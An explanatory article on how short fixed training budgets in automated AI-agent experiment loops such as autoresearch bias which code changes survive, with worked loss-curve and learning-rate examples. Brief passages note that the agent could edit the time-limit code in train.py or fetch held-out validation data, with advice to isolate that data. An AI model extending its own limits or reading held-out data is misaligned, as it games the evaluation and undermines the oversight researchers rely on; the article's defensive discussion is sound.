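# Short fixed compute budgets and biased findings in automated machine-learning experiments

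## Automated experiment loops and the question of short runs

In an automated experiment loop, an AI agent improves machine-learning code by trial and error. The agent edits the program that trains a model, runs it for a short time, keeps the edit if the score improves, and then tries another. The loop can run a hundred experiments overnight because each one is much shorter than the training that people want to improve, and usually uses a much smaller model.

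The loop uses many short training runs, called *search runs*, to decide which changes to keep. A *target run* is the longer or larger training run where people intend to use those changes. A change *transfers* if it still helps in the target run. Some changes may help in the first few minutes of training but lose their advantage, or do harm, when training continues for hours. If a loop tends to keep such changes, its log of successes does not reliably show which changes transfer.

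Agents already do a good deal of machine-learning research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. The company now tracks the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The 26% covers all kinds of research work, so it doesn't show how common short-run loops are. But an agent that chooses experiments has the same reason as a person to prefer quick ones, and it can run many more of them before anyone looks at the results.

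### The autoresearch procedure

The best-known loop is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. Karpathy was a founding employee of OpenAI, later led AI at Tesla and now works independently (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). In the README of *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) sets out rules for three main files. Nobody changes prepare.py, which downloads the data and contains the scoring code. The agent may change anything in train.py, which contains the model and the training procedure. The human writes program.md, a page of instructions in plain English.

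One round goes as follows:

1. The agent looks at the current state of the code and edits train.py to try an idea.
2. The edited program trains a small language model for five minutes on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. Start-up and compilation time do not count.
3. The scoring code reports how well the trained model predicts text it has not trained on.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the agent saves the edit. If not, it restores the previous version.
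5. The agent begins again without asking anyone.

This is a *keep-or-discard loop*. It holds one program at a time, the *incumbent*, and replaces it only when a changed version scores better. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. Kahn reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

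Every search run gets the same five minutes of wall-clock training time, whatever the agent has changed. Karpathy gives two reasons for this *fixed time budget*. It makes experiments directly comparable even when the agent alters the model's size or the amount of text it processes at once, and it means that the loop will find the best model for the user's own machine "in that time budget". Karpathy concedes that the rule also prevents people with different hardware from comparing their results.

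A fast GPU trains on more text in five minutes than a laptop does. Karpathy recommends different starting settings for small computers, including half as many layers and a much smaller batch of text per step. This advice makes sense only if good settings depend on how much training fits into the five minutes. Good settings should then also change when someone runs the winning program on a budget of hours.

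A reader's notes on the code, *karpathy/autoresearch*, point out that the code only lightly enforces the time limit. The 300-second constant is in prepare.py, but the line that stops training when the time is up is in train.py, which the agent edits. Nothing technical prevents the agent from giving itself longer runs, but the written instructions have been enough in practice, at least with Claude as the agent.

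Critics told Karpathy that the loop repeats what laboratories have done for years with AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings. Kahn quotes Karpathy's reply that the older methods were far weaker, since a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Both sides can be right, because the agent can choose from a wider range of changes than an AutoML system could but still judges each one by a short run.

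### What happens in a training run

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the *weights*. A *training run* starts from random weights and improves them in many small steps. At each step, the program takes some text, has the model predict every next token in it, computes the *loss*, which measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. For a single token, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

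People or agents choose the settings of this process, the *hyperparameters*, before the run starts. The *learning rate* sets how far the weights move at each step. Training is slow if the rate is too low, but the weights overshoot and the loss may rise if it is too high. Most programs vary the rate during the run according to a *learning-rate schedule*. The *batch size* is the amount of text used in one step. A larger batch gives a more reliable direction, but fewer steps fit into the same time. *Depth* is the number of layers the input passes through, and *width* is how many numbers each layer carries for each token. Increasing either gives the model more capacity but makes every step slower. A *random seed* is a number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights, so two runs of the same program with different seeds end with slightly different losses.

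A model can do well on its training text partly by memorising it, so researchers measure progress on a *validation set*, text that they keep out of training. Autoresearch reports the validation loss in *bits per byte* (BPB), where lower is better:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\sum_i -\ln p_i}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the loss to bits. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. For example, a model with a loss of 2.8 per token and an average of four bytes per token has a BPB of about 1.01. A second model has a higher loss of 3.3 per token, but its tokens average five bytes, so its BPB is about 0.95 and it is the better predictor.

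O'Reilly published one user's account of a session of 40 experiments. The agent kept nine and discarded 28, and the other three crashed. It cut the depth from eight layers to seven, retuned the learning-rate schedule, and lowered the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, from 0.2 to 0.05. Validation loss improved by 5.9%. After nine experiments in a row produced nothing worth keeping, the user read the logs and found that a code-checking tool had been resetting one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the file. Some of the scores therefore came from code that differed from what the agent had written. Even with that fault fixed, the user could not tell from the session whether seven layers and weak weight decay would also be the right choice for a run of several hours.

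### How a search run differs from the target run

The most obvious difference is length, or *training horizon*, which researchers count in steps, tokens or minutes. Autoresearch uses a simplified version of Karpathy's larger project *nanochat*. Training a model about as capable as OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 in nanochat takes around two hours on eight H100 GPUs, which is 24 times as long as a search run and uses 192 times the GPU time. A night of 100 search runs uses about eight GPU-hours, half as much as one such target run, which is why nobody tests every idea at full length.

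Run length matters because some choices hurt performance early in training but improve it later. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) treats warmup, which starts with a low learning rate and raises it gradually, as one such choice. Its experiments also suggest that longer trials are not always more informative. The researchers fitted their method on runs cut off at various points between 20,000 and 64,000 steps, then judged the resulting choices at 128,000. Lengthening the runs changed the error most when they were still short, and made little consistent difference after that.

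Search runs usually use a smaller model as well. Autoresearch starts with a depth of eight, while the GPT-2-level model in nanochat has about 26 layers. A small or briefly trained model that stands in for the real one is called a *proxy model*. In Karpathy's plan for large laboratories, agents would tune small proxy models, and then, in words that Kahn quotes, "you promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Model size and training length are separate variables, so a change that still helps in a longer run may fail in a deeper model.

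The search score is also a noisy measurement. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which describes a research agent for aerospace control problems, uses the term *seed noise* for the amount a score changes from one seed to the next for reasons unrelated to the agent's edits. A real gain has to exceed this noise. In a blog post, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), a developer tested whether chance could explain the gains from several changes to a training program. The best change had improved the result by 2%, and another by only 0.3%. The developer trained seven more models and found that different starting weights alone shifted the result quite a lot, while other randomness during training had little effect.

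The loop also takes its noisy measurement on the same validation set every time. After several hundred rounds, the current best program owes part of its score to happening to suit that text and those seeds. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the best of many noisy scores overstates the true value. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) models this for loops that keep whatever scores better. The usual safeguard is to separate the *selection set*, which the loop uses to choose programs, from a *held-out set*, which it does not. Agents make that separation harder to maintain, because an agent that can run any code could fetch or rebuild the held-out data itself. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), which applies the same keep-or-revert cycle to economic forecasting, therefore advises researchers to store that data outside the agent's workspace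 and to consider cutting off its internet access.

These differences call for different remedies. Repeating a five-minute run with ten seeds measures five-minute results more precisely but gives no information about longer runs. Training the small model for a day removes the difference in run length, but the model is still smaller than the target. When a change fails in the target run, the failure alone does not show which difference caused it.

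### Advantages that shrink and advantages that reverse

*Bias* here means a loop's systematic tendency to select changes whose advantage shrinks or reverses in the target run. One disappointing change doesn't prove bias, because the failures have to result from how the loop tests and selects changes.

Let $g_S$ be the true reduction in BPB that a change brings in search runs, averaged over many seeds and fresh text, and let $g_T$ be its reduction in the target run. The loop keeps a change when $g_S$ plus measurement error is above zero. If $g_T$ is smaller than $g_S$ but still positive, the advantage has shrunk. The researcher has overestimated the change and perhaps put effort into it that would have been more useful elsewhere, but the change still improves the target run. If $g_T$ is negative, the advantage has reversed, and the change makes the target run worse.

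Some shrinking is normal even for an excellent change. Loss tends to fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and a common approximation is $L(t) = E + a\,t^{-b}$, where $t$ is training time, $E$ is a floor that the loss approaches, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Suppose a change makes training 10% faster from start to finish, so that the new program reaches at time $t$ the loss that the old one reaches at $1.1t$. The gap between them is

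$$L(t) - L(1.1t) = a\,t^{-b}\left(1 - 1.1^{-b}\right),$$

which gets smaller as $t$ grows. With $b = 0.3$, chosen for illustration, a run 24 times as long leaves only about 39% of the original gap, although the change saves the same proportion of training time as before. A smaller gain in BPB is thus weak evidence against a change, and time saved in reaching a given loss is often the fairer measure. For an advantage to reverse, the two loss curves have to cross.

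Crossing also matters between two changes that both help. Suppose change A lowers BPB by 0.010 in search runs and 0.004 in the target run, while change B lowers it by 0.006 and 0.005. This is a *rank reversal*, in which the better of two options in search runs is the worse one in the target run. If the program has room for only one change, a researcher who relies on the loop's scores will pick A, which still improves the target run but by 0.001 BPB less than B would.

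*Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) reports a recent case in which the preferred training settings changed with the compute budget. It studies looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. Training can trace errors back through more or fewer of those passes, but tracing them further uses compute that could go to additional training steps. At the short budget, the selection rule chose a tracing window of K4+ and a learning rate of 0.016. At the long budget, it chose K8 and 0.008. An automated loop limited to the short budget would have chosen the first pair. The comparison does not establish how much such a choice would hurt performance in general.

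An average can hide whether individual advantages have shrunk or reversed. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents do better when they remember earlier tasks. The study concerns agents' memory rather than training changes, but it illustrates the problem. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, all five agents did better with memory, by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with memory. The average alone would suggest that the lead had only shrunk. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, however, so a small deficit at the end may be chance. Similarly, twenty kept edits may together speed up a larger model even though a few of them slow it down, and a researcher would have to test them separately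 to find out which.

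## What a fixed time limit rewards

The amount of training that fits into a fixed time budget depends on the program. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for research agents built on Karpathy's training code. In ten minutes on an A100 GPU, the benchmark's starting program makes 761 updates to the weights and processes 399 million tokens, or about 524,000 tokens and 0.79 seconds per update. A five-minute search run on the same GPU would allow about 380 updates.

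A rough formula shows how an agent can raise that number. Training a model with $N$ parameters, or weights, takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations per token, an approximation that *Power Lines* (2025), a study of batch size and weight decay, uses to estimate training times. If each update processes $B$ tokens and the GPU performs $R$ operations per second, the number of updates in $T$ seconds is

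$$S \approx \frac{R\,T}{6\,N\,B}.$$

The time limit fixes $T$, but the agent can still raise $S$ by shrinking the batch or the model, or by writing code that runs more operations per second on the GPU.

Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates on the same amount of text. With this change, Chen and colleagues' starting program would make about 1,520 updates in ten minutes instead of 761. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces Karpathy's chart of 83 experiments. The first improvement on the chart is halving the batch size from 524,000 tokens to 262,000, with the note "more steps".

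Extra updates are especially valuable early in training. Larger batches make each update more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Researchers call the batch size where those returns start to diminish the *critical batch size*. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), training at that size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data, which is roughly the best compromise.

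Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how this point moves during training. They took saved copies of two language models from different stages of training, trained each copy for 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. This critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens per batch. A five-minute run on an A100 covers only about 200 million tokens in total, so it stays within the early phase, when large batches waste the most work.

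A longer run can use larger batches efficiently. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on model size. Someone who checks an agent's batch size on a larger model, but with equally little data, may therefore miss the problem. A five-minute limit still does not favour very small batches, because they leave much of the GPU idle and lower $R$.

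A fixed time limit favors smaller models, since halving $N$ doubles both the number of updates and the amount of text that fit into the limit. Qu and Lu (2026) prevented this in the five-minute loop of *Bilevel Autoresearch* by fixing the model's depth and width ratio, but they let the agent change the batch size.

Speed does not fully explain why small models do well in short runs. *Pythia* (2026), a study of time-series models, compared five model sizes using the same number of updates for each, so the larger models used more computation. The best size was still "Tiny" at 10,000 updates per training stage, "Small" at 30,000 and "Medium" at 50,000. If language models behave similarly, a large model is at a disadvantage in a short run even when it makes as many updates as a small one, and a time limit adds to that disadvantage.

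Faster code is the least worrying of the three routes. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), an agent found a slow implementation of attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the text. Repairing it freed up training time, later edits used that time to train on more tokens, and the benchmark score improved. Such a repair should also help a long run on similar hardware. Karpathy warns that the default attention pattern "may be very inefficient" on small computers, so an edit that speeds up training on one machine can slow it down on another.

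Agents can also gain speed by leaving out useful but slow computation. The blog The New Guard describes 127 experiments with autoresearch on a laptop GPU. Its author concluded that every "smart" technique made the five-minute score worse and only making the model faster helped. The sessions could not show which of those techniques would have improved the score in an hour-long run.

### Limits in minutes, tokens, updates and operations

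A loop could also stop each run after a fixed number of tokens, updates or arithmetic operations. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) argues that different limits can produce different winners among optimizers, the rules that turn errors into changes of the weights. Xu gives the example of an optimizer that needs 20% fewer tokens to reach a given loss but makes each step 5% slower. It saves 20% under a token limit but only 16% in minutes, because $0.80 \times 1.05 = 0.84$. Another optimizer may save no tokens but use so little memory that it allows a batch four times as large.

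*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) measures training in wall-clock time because that is what matters to people who train models. Counting steps would not reward a method for using the time a GPU spends waiting for data. Measuring wall-clock time requires everyone to use standard hardware, and it makes the result depend partly on the quality of the software.

*No Train No Gain* (2023) also objects that timings fluctuate even on one machine, for instance because of background processes. It proposes using *reference system time*, which is the number of updates in a run multiplied by the time one update takes on an agreed machine. In an autoresearch loop, this would remove the effect of accidental delays, but it would still favor small models and small batches.

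Counting operations gives the same figure on any hardware, but *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) points out that the count ignores how much faster GPUs perform operations in parallel than one after another. A design with few operations can therefore be slow if each has to wait for the previous one.

| Limit set in | Cost that the limit ignores | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Memory and number of operations, if the hardware is fast enough | Small models, small batches, fast code |
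| Tokens | Time and computation per token | Small batches; larger models and slower optimizers than a limit in minutes |
| Updates | Text and computation per update | Large batches and expensive updates |
| Operations | How quickly the hardware performs them | Small batches and designs with little arithmetic, even slow ones |

Chen and colleagues ran separate searches for several of these quantities. Three searches scored programs by the tokens, updates or time they needed to bring loss below 1.05 BPB, and a fourth scored them by operations per token. With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, the best programs cut tokens from 399 million to 152 million, updates from 761 to 267, time from 600 seconds to 210, and operations per token from 239 million to 52 million. Each reduction comes from a different search, so no single program achieved all four.

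The definitions still allow shortcuts. In the search for fewer updates, Chen and colleagues capped the model's size, memory use and operations per token, but an agent could still reduce the number of updates by putting more text into each one. Their count of operations also leaves out the optimizer's work, so it understates the total computation, especially for programs whose optimizers do a lot of it.

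Setting the limit in tokens instead of minutes does not in itself make a run longer. On that A100, a limit of 200 million tokens would stop the starting program after about five minutes, so any change whose benefits appear later would still look like a failure.

### How two loss curves cross

The following example is invented. Let $t$ be training time in units of five minutes, and suppose that two recipes have these losses in BPB:

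$$L_S(t) = 0.95 + \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{t}}, \qquad L_L(t) = 0.90 + \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

Recipe S might train a small model with a small batch, and recipe L a larger model. S learns quickly but can never get below 0.95, while L starts badly but can approach 0.90.

| Training time | $t$ | Recipe S | Recipe L | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 1.150 | 1.250 | S by 0.100 |
| 20 minutes | 4 | 1.050 | 1.075 | S by 0.025 |
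| 45 minutes | 9 | 1.017 | 1.017 | Equal |
| 2 hours | 24 | 0.991 | 0.971 | L by 0.019 |
| 12 hours | 144 | 0.967 | 0.929 | L by 0.038 |

A five-minute loop picks S. Ten-minute runs would give the same answer, as S would then lead by 0.056.

For the general case, write the losses as $E_S + a_S t^{-b}$ and $E_L + a_L t^{-b}$, with the same $b$ for both. At the crossing time $t^*$ the losses are equal, so

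$$(a_L - a_S)\,(t^*)^{-b} = E_S - E_L, \qquad t^* = \left(\frac{a_L - a_S}{E_S - E_L}\right)^{1/b}.$$

In the example, $b = 1/2$ and $t^* = (0.15/0.05)^2 = 9$. The curves cross only if L has both the lower floor and the larger early penalty. If S had both the smaller early penalty and the lower floor, it would always lead.

The crossing time depends heavily on the floors, which are hard to estimate from a short run. If L's floor were 0.925 instead of 0.90, the curves would cross at $t = 36$, or three hours. A researcher who sees only the first five minutes cannot tell whether the curves will cross at 45 minutes, at three hours, or never.

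### A factorial test on the autoresearch program

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) is the most detailed test of these effects. It includes 613 runs of a program adapted from autoresearch, 569 on a Windows machine with an A100 GPU and 44 on a Linux machine with an L40S.

The main experiment varied five settings, each with a low and a high value. Chavarro Polania ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that each value appears in eight of them, evenly mixed with the values of the other settings. In this *fractional factorial design*, the effect of a setting is the average score of its eight high combinations minus the average of its eight low ones. Every run provides information about all five settings, whereas a keep-or-discard log mostly shows how each edit compared with the incumbent program at the time. Running only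 half the combinations makes it harder to tell how settings interact, but it barely affects the estimates for single settings.

The table gives the effects in BPB. A positive number means that the higher value did worse.

| Setting, low to high | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, 262,144 to 524,288 tokens | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
| Depth, 6 to 8 layers | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
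| Width per layer of depth, 48 to 72 | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| Learning rate of the main weights, 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
| Share of the run with a falling learning rate, 0.25 to 0.50 | +0.045 | +0.005 | −0.001 |

The two batch sizes come from the first improvement on Karpathy's chart. Doubling the batch size worsens the result less than a fifth as much at ten minutes as at two, and the penalty for a wider model almost disappears.

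The 2-minute figures come from one run of each combination. Chavarro Polania repeated all 16 combinations with five seeds at both 5 and 10 minutes, for a total of 160 runs. The effects of batch size, depth, width and learning rate remained clearly different from zero at both lengths. The last setting, which belongs to the learning-rate schedule, had no detectable effect in these repeats, so its 2-minute penalty may have been noise.

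A penalty that shrinks with longer training does not prove that the order will eventually reverse. In two more invented cases, a change trails by 0.100 BPB at five minutes and by 0.025 at twenty. With $t$ in units of five minutes, the gap in the first case is $0.15/\sqrt{t} - 0.05$, as between recipes S and L, and it reaches zero after 45 minutes. In the second case the gap is $0.10/t$, which shrinks but never reaches zero. At ten minutes the two gaps are 0.056 and 0.050, and noise could easily hide the difference between them.

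A smaller test comes closer to showing a crossing. Chavarro Polania ran six configurations with five seeds each at all three time limits. Two of them had an intermediate width ratio of 64, one with six layers and one with eight. The deeper model was worse by 0.117 BPB at two minutes and 0.019 at five, then ahead by 0.0005 at ten, which is effectively a tie. Seed choice accounted for only 0.4% of the variation, so the large early penalty is unlikely to be due to chance.

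The study also compared the factorial design with two simpler search methods. A greedy search of 20 ten-minute runs accepted nine changes and reached 1.0903 BPB. It had adopted six layers and the smaller batch by its seventh step. In five sets of 16 random draws, the best scores averaged 1.0906, and two of the sets beat the greedy result. The best draw in each set also had six layers and the smaller batch. Greedy acceptance therefore cannot explain this preference, since random search with ten-minute runs selected the same settings.

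Chavarro Polania then trained four configurations for longer on the Windows machine: the eight-layer model with the width ratio of 64, the greedy winner, the best configuration from the factorial design, and a control chosen in advance from outside the favoured region.

| Configuration | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, 50.3 million parameters | 1.096 | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
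| Greedy winner, six layers, 39.8 million | 1.090 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.939 |
| Factorial winner, six layers, 39.8 million | 1.089 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Control | 1.140 | 1.002 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

The eight-layer model ranks third at ten minutes and first at 60 minutes. With four seeds per configuration at 60 minutes, all of its runs beat every run of the greedy winner. Its average lead over the greedy winner roughly doubled from one hour to 12, although the two longest tests had only two seeds each. A loop that selected programs by their ten-minute results would have rejected the one that did best over a day.

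The ranking at ten minutes is less certain than it appears in the table. The greedy winner's figure is the single best score from its search. In the six-configuration test, the eight-layer model was already slightly ahead, on average, of the best factorial configurations at ten minutes.

The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Chavarro Polania presents the eight-layer model as the product of a staged method, in which a researcher first finds the harmful settings and then refines the rest. But the model also has about a quarter more parameters than the two winners, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the method from that of size. This matters less for biased selection, because if size explains the result, ten-minute runs still penalised a larger model that was better in the long run, as the update formula would predict.

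The Linux results fit that explanation less well. On Linux, the eight-layer model was best at every length, including 10 minutes, and the factorial winner came last at both 10 and 60 minutes. The control also beat the greedy winner at every length. The Linux runs made less progress in 10 minutes, which should have helped the smaller models if only the number of updates mattered. Some of the apparent effect of training time on the main machine may therefore be specific to its hardware and software.

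The study measures only validation loss, not performance on other tasks. It also does not test methods such as successive halving, which gives longer runs to the candidates that do best in short ones.

A limit far longer than ten minutes can still be short for the task. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) tuned models that predict physical simulations, giving each run 12 hours. Depending on the dataset, that allowed between 4 and 596 passes through the training data, and 7 of the 17 selected runs were still improving when they stopped. Pincha and colleagues argue that the limit favoured small models and aggressive learning-rate schedules. When they allowed 36 hours on one dataset, the error fell by a further factor of 4.7.

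## Learning-rate choices that suit only short runs

Pincha and colleagues suspected that their time limit favoured aggressive learning-rate schedules, but the main theoretical study of short training runs found that such runs favour learning rates that are too low. Both can be right, because the direction of the bias depends on whether a short run is the unfinished beginning of a long one or a complete run in which the learning rate has already come down.

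### The noisy quadratic model

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named the problem *short-horizon bias* and gave the first full analysis of it. They studied meta-optimization, in which a program tunes the learning rate, or a whole training method, by repeatedly training a model and measuring its loss after a set number of steps. Because such tuning can need thousands of training runs, researchers measured the loss after perhaps a few hundred steps and hoped the settings would also suit much longer training.

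The analysis uses a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The loss is a separate parabola in each direction $i$, with its minimum at zero:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\left(\theta_i^2 + \sigma_i^2\right).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight and $h_i$ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as that weight moves away from its minimum. In real training, each step uses a random sample of the data, so it points only roughly in the right direction. Wu and colleagues imitate this by shifting the minimum at random before every step, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The learning rate doesn't affect the constant $\sigma_i^2$ term in the loss, so the figures in the worked examples below are for the *excess loss*, which excludes that term.

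The simplest training method is stochastic gradient descent without momentum (momentum carries part of the previous step over into the next). One step at learning rate $\alpha$ changes a weight from $\theta$ to $(1-\alpha h)\theta + \alpha h \sigma \xi$, where $\xi$ is a standard normal random number. The mean $E$ and variance $V$ of the weight therefore change as follows:

$$E_{t+1} = (1-\alpha h)\,E_t, \qquad V_{t+1} = (1-\alpha h)^2\,V_t + (\alpha h \sigma)^2.$$

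The excess loss depends only on $A = E^2 + V$, the average squared distance from the minimum:

$$A_{t+1} = (1-\alpha h)^2 A_t + (\alpha h\sigma)^2.$$

The first term moves the weight closer to the minimum, and the second adds noise. At a constant learning rate, $A$ settles at $\sigma^2 \alpha h/(2-\alpha h)$, where the two effects balance. With a lower rate, the weight settles closer to the minimum but takes longer to get there.

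### When looking one step ahead is enough

A greedy schedule picks, at each step, the rate that gives the lowest loss immediately afterwards. With only one direction, setting the derivative of $A_{t+1}$ to zero gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{A_t}{h\,(A_t+\sigma^2)}, \qquad A_{t+1} = \frac{A_t\,\sigma^2}{A_t+\sigma^2}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that this schedule is also the best one for any number of steps. In the recursion, a smaller $A$ now can never lead to a larger $A$ later, whatever rate comes next, so temporarily accepting a higher loss never helps. The same reasoning covers many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise, because the same rate is then best for all of them.

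Greedy choices are also optimal when there is no noise, even if the curvatures differ, provided the schedule chooses both the learning rate and the momentum at each step. Wu and colleagues rely on a result by Martens and Grosse, who showed that choosing both greedily is equivalent to the conjugate gradient method, and no gradient-based method can reach a lower loss in the same number of steps.

The argument fails when the problem has both noise and unequal curvatures. A single learning rate must then work for steep directions, where the weights soon reach the minimum but noise keeps pushing them away from it, and for flat directions, where they still have far to go. Lowering the rate reduces the effect of noise in the steep directions, so the loss drops at once, but progress in the flat directions almost stops. The current loss does not show this slowdown, because two sets of weights can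 have the same loss with the remaining error in different directions.

Wu and colleagues compared schedules on a problem with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. The greedy schedule ended with a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed learning rate and momentum and 4.25 for a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before starting to lower it, and the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell during those steps. When the researchers removed the noise but kept the curvatures, the greedy and optimised schedules gave the same result.

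### A worked example with two directions

A two-direction example has a steep direction with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.01. The noise variances are the inverse of the curvatures, 1 and 100, as in the 1,000-direction problem. Training starts at (1, 10), so each direction contributes 0.5 to the initial excess loss of 1.

Compare learning rates of 1 and 0.1. In the steep direction, a rate of 1 makes $1-\alpha h$ zero, so every step jumps straight to that step's randomly shifted minimum and the contribution to the loss stays at 0.5 for good. In the flat direction, each step multiplies the average distance by 0.99 at the high rate and by 0.999 at the low one. The recursion gives these values for excess loss:

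| Training | Rate | Steep direction | Flat direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1 | 0.500 | 0.409 | 0.909 |
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.490 | 0.574 |
| 200 steps | 1 | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.511 |
| 200 steps | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.335 | 0.361 |
| 200 steps, then 20 at rate 0.1 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 200 steps, then 20 at rate 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.322 | 0.348 |

The low rate is ahead after both 10 and 200 steps. Another 20 steps at a rate of 0.1 then remove nearly all the noise that the high rate left in the steep direction, and the high rate moves ahead. This would never have happened at constant rates, because the high rate cannot get below 0.5.

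In this example, finishing the run matters more than making it long. If the 20 steps at 0.1 come after only 10 steps, the excess loss is 0.43 for the high rate and 0.50 for the low one, so comparing complete runs of 30 steps correctly favors the high rate. Comparing unfinished runs of 200 steps wrongly favors the low rate.

### Unfinished runs of neural networks

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. In one experiment they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using the schedule

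$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/5000)^{\beta}}.$$

In one experiment, researchers tuned the initial rate $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$ to minimize the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps, then trained for 20,000 steps with each resulting schedule. The exponent chosen at 100 steps was over a hundred times the one chosen at 20,000, and the schedule that used it ended with a training loss more than a thousand times higher. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the schedule tuned at 1,000 steps still did noticeably worse on test images than those tuned on longer runs.

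The formula makes the failure especially severe. To halve the rate within 100 steps, $\beta$ has to be about 35. With that value, the formula divides the initial rate by $5^{35}$, or about $3\times10^{24}$, by step 20,000, and training would have stopped long before then. Much of the damage therefore comes from continuing a schedule past the length it was tuned for. Stretching the schedule to the new length would avoid this part of the damage.

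In a second set of experiments, Wu and colleagues used a tuner that looked five steps ahead to adjust the learning rate and momentum during training. They tested it on the digit network and on a network that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The tuner soon cut the learning rate to very small values, whatever the starting rate, and a fixed rate chosen by hand did far better. When the researchers removed the noise from the look-ahead by using the same batch of data for all five steps, the tuner set the rate so high that training became unstable.

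These experiments use small networks and automatic tuners that minimize the short-run loss very thoroughly. An agent that tries a dozen learning rates would not lower the learning rate as far. Wu and colleagues warn that this is not reassuring, because it means a better tuner would produce worse training.

Language-model researchers face a related problem when they take results from an unfinished run. Many runs use a *cosine schedule*, in which the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave and reaches its lowest point at the planned end of the run. The Kempner Institute's *Anytime Pretraining* compares checkpoints from one long cosine run with separate runs whose schedules end at each checkpoint. At intermediate budgets, the long run's checkpoints are substantially worse because their learning rate is still high. A researcher who compares a half-finished run with a finished one would therefore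 underrate the half-finished run. Even when runs are compared at the same point, the ranking of optimizers can flip as the learning rate decays.

### Complete short runs favour rates that are too high

Now suppose that every run completes its own decay. In the two-direction problem, let each run use its peak rate for the first 80% of its steps and a tenth of that rate for the last 20%. The recursion gives these excess losses:

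| Peak rate | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.028 |
| 0.3 | 0.337 | 0.012 |

A researcher who tuned on complete 100-step runs would choose a peak rate of 1. At 1,000 steps, that rate leaves more than twice the excess loss that a peak rate of 0.3 does. Large steps are necessary to cover the distance in the flat direction within 100 steps, but 1,000 steps are enough at either rate. Most of the loss remaining after the longer run is therefore due to noise, and the lower rate leaves less of it.

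This effect requires noise. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, analyse a simple network that uses all its training data at every step, so its updates contain no sampling noise. As training gets longer, the best constant rate for a very wide network settles at a fixed value instead of continuing to fall. The largest and smallest curvatures that matter for the task determine that value.

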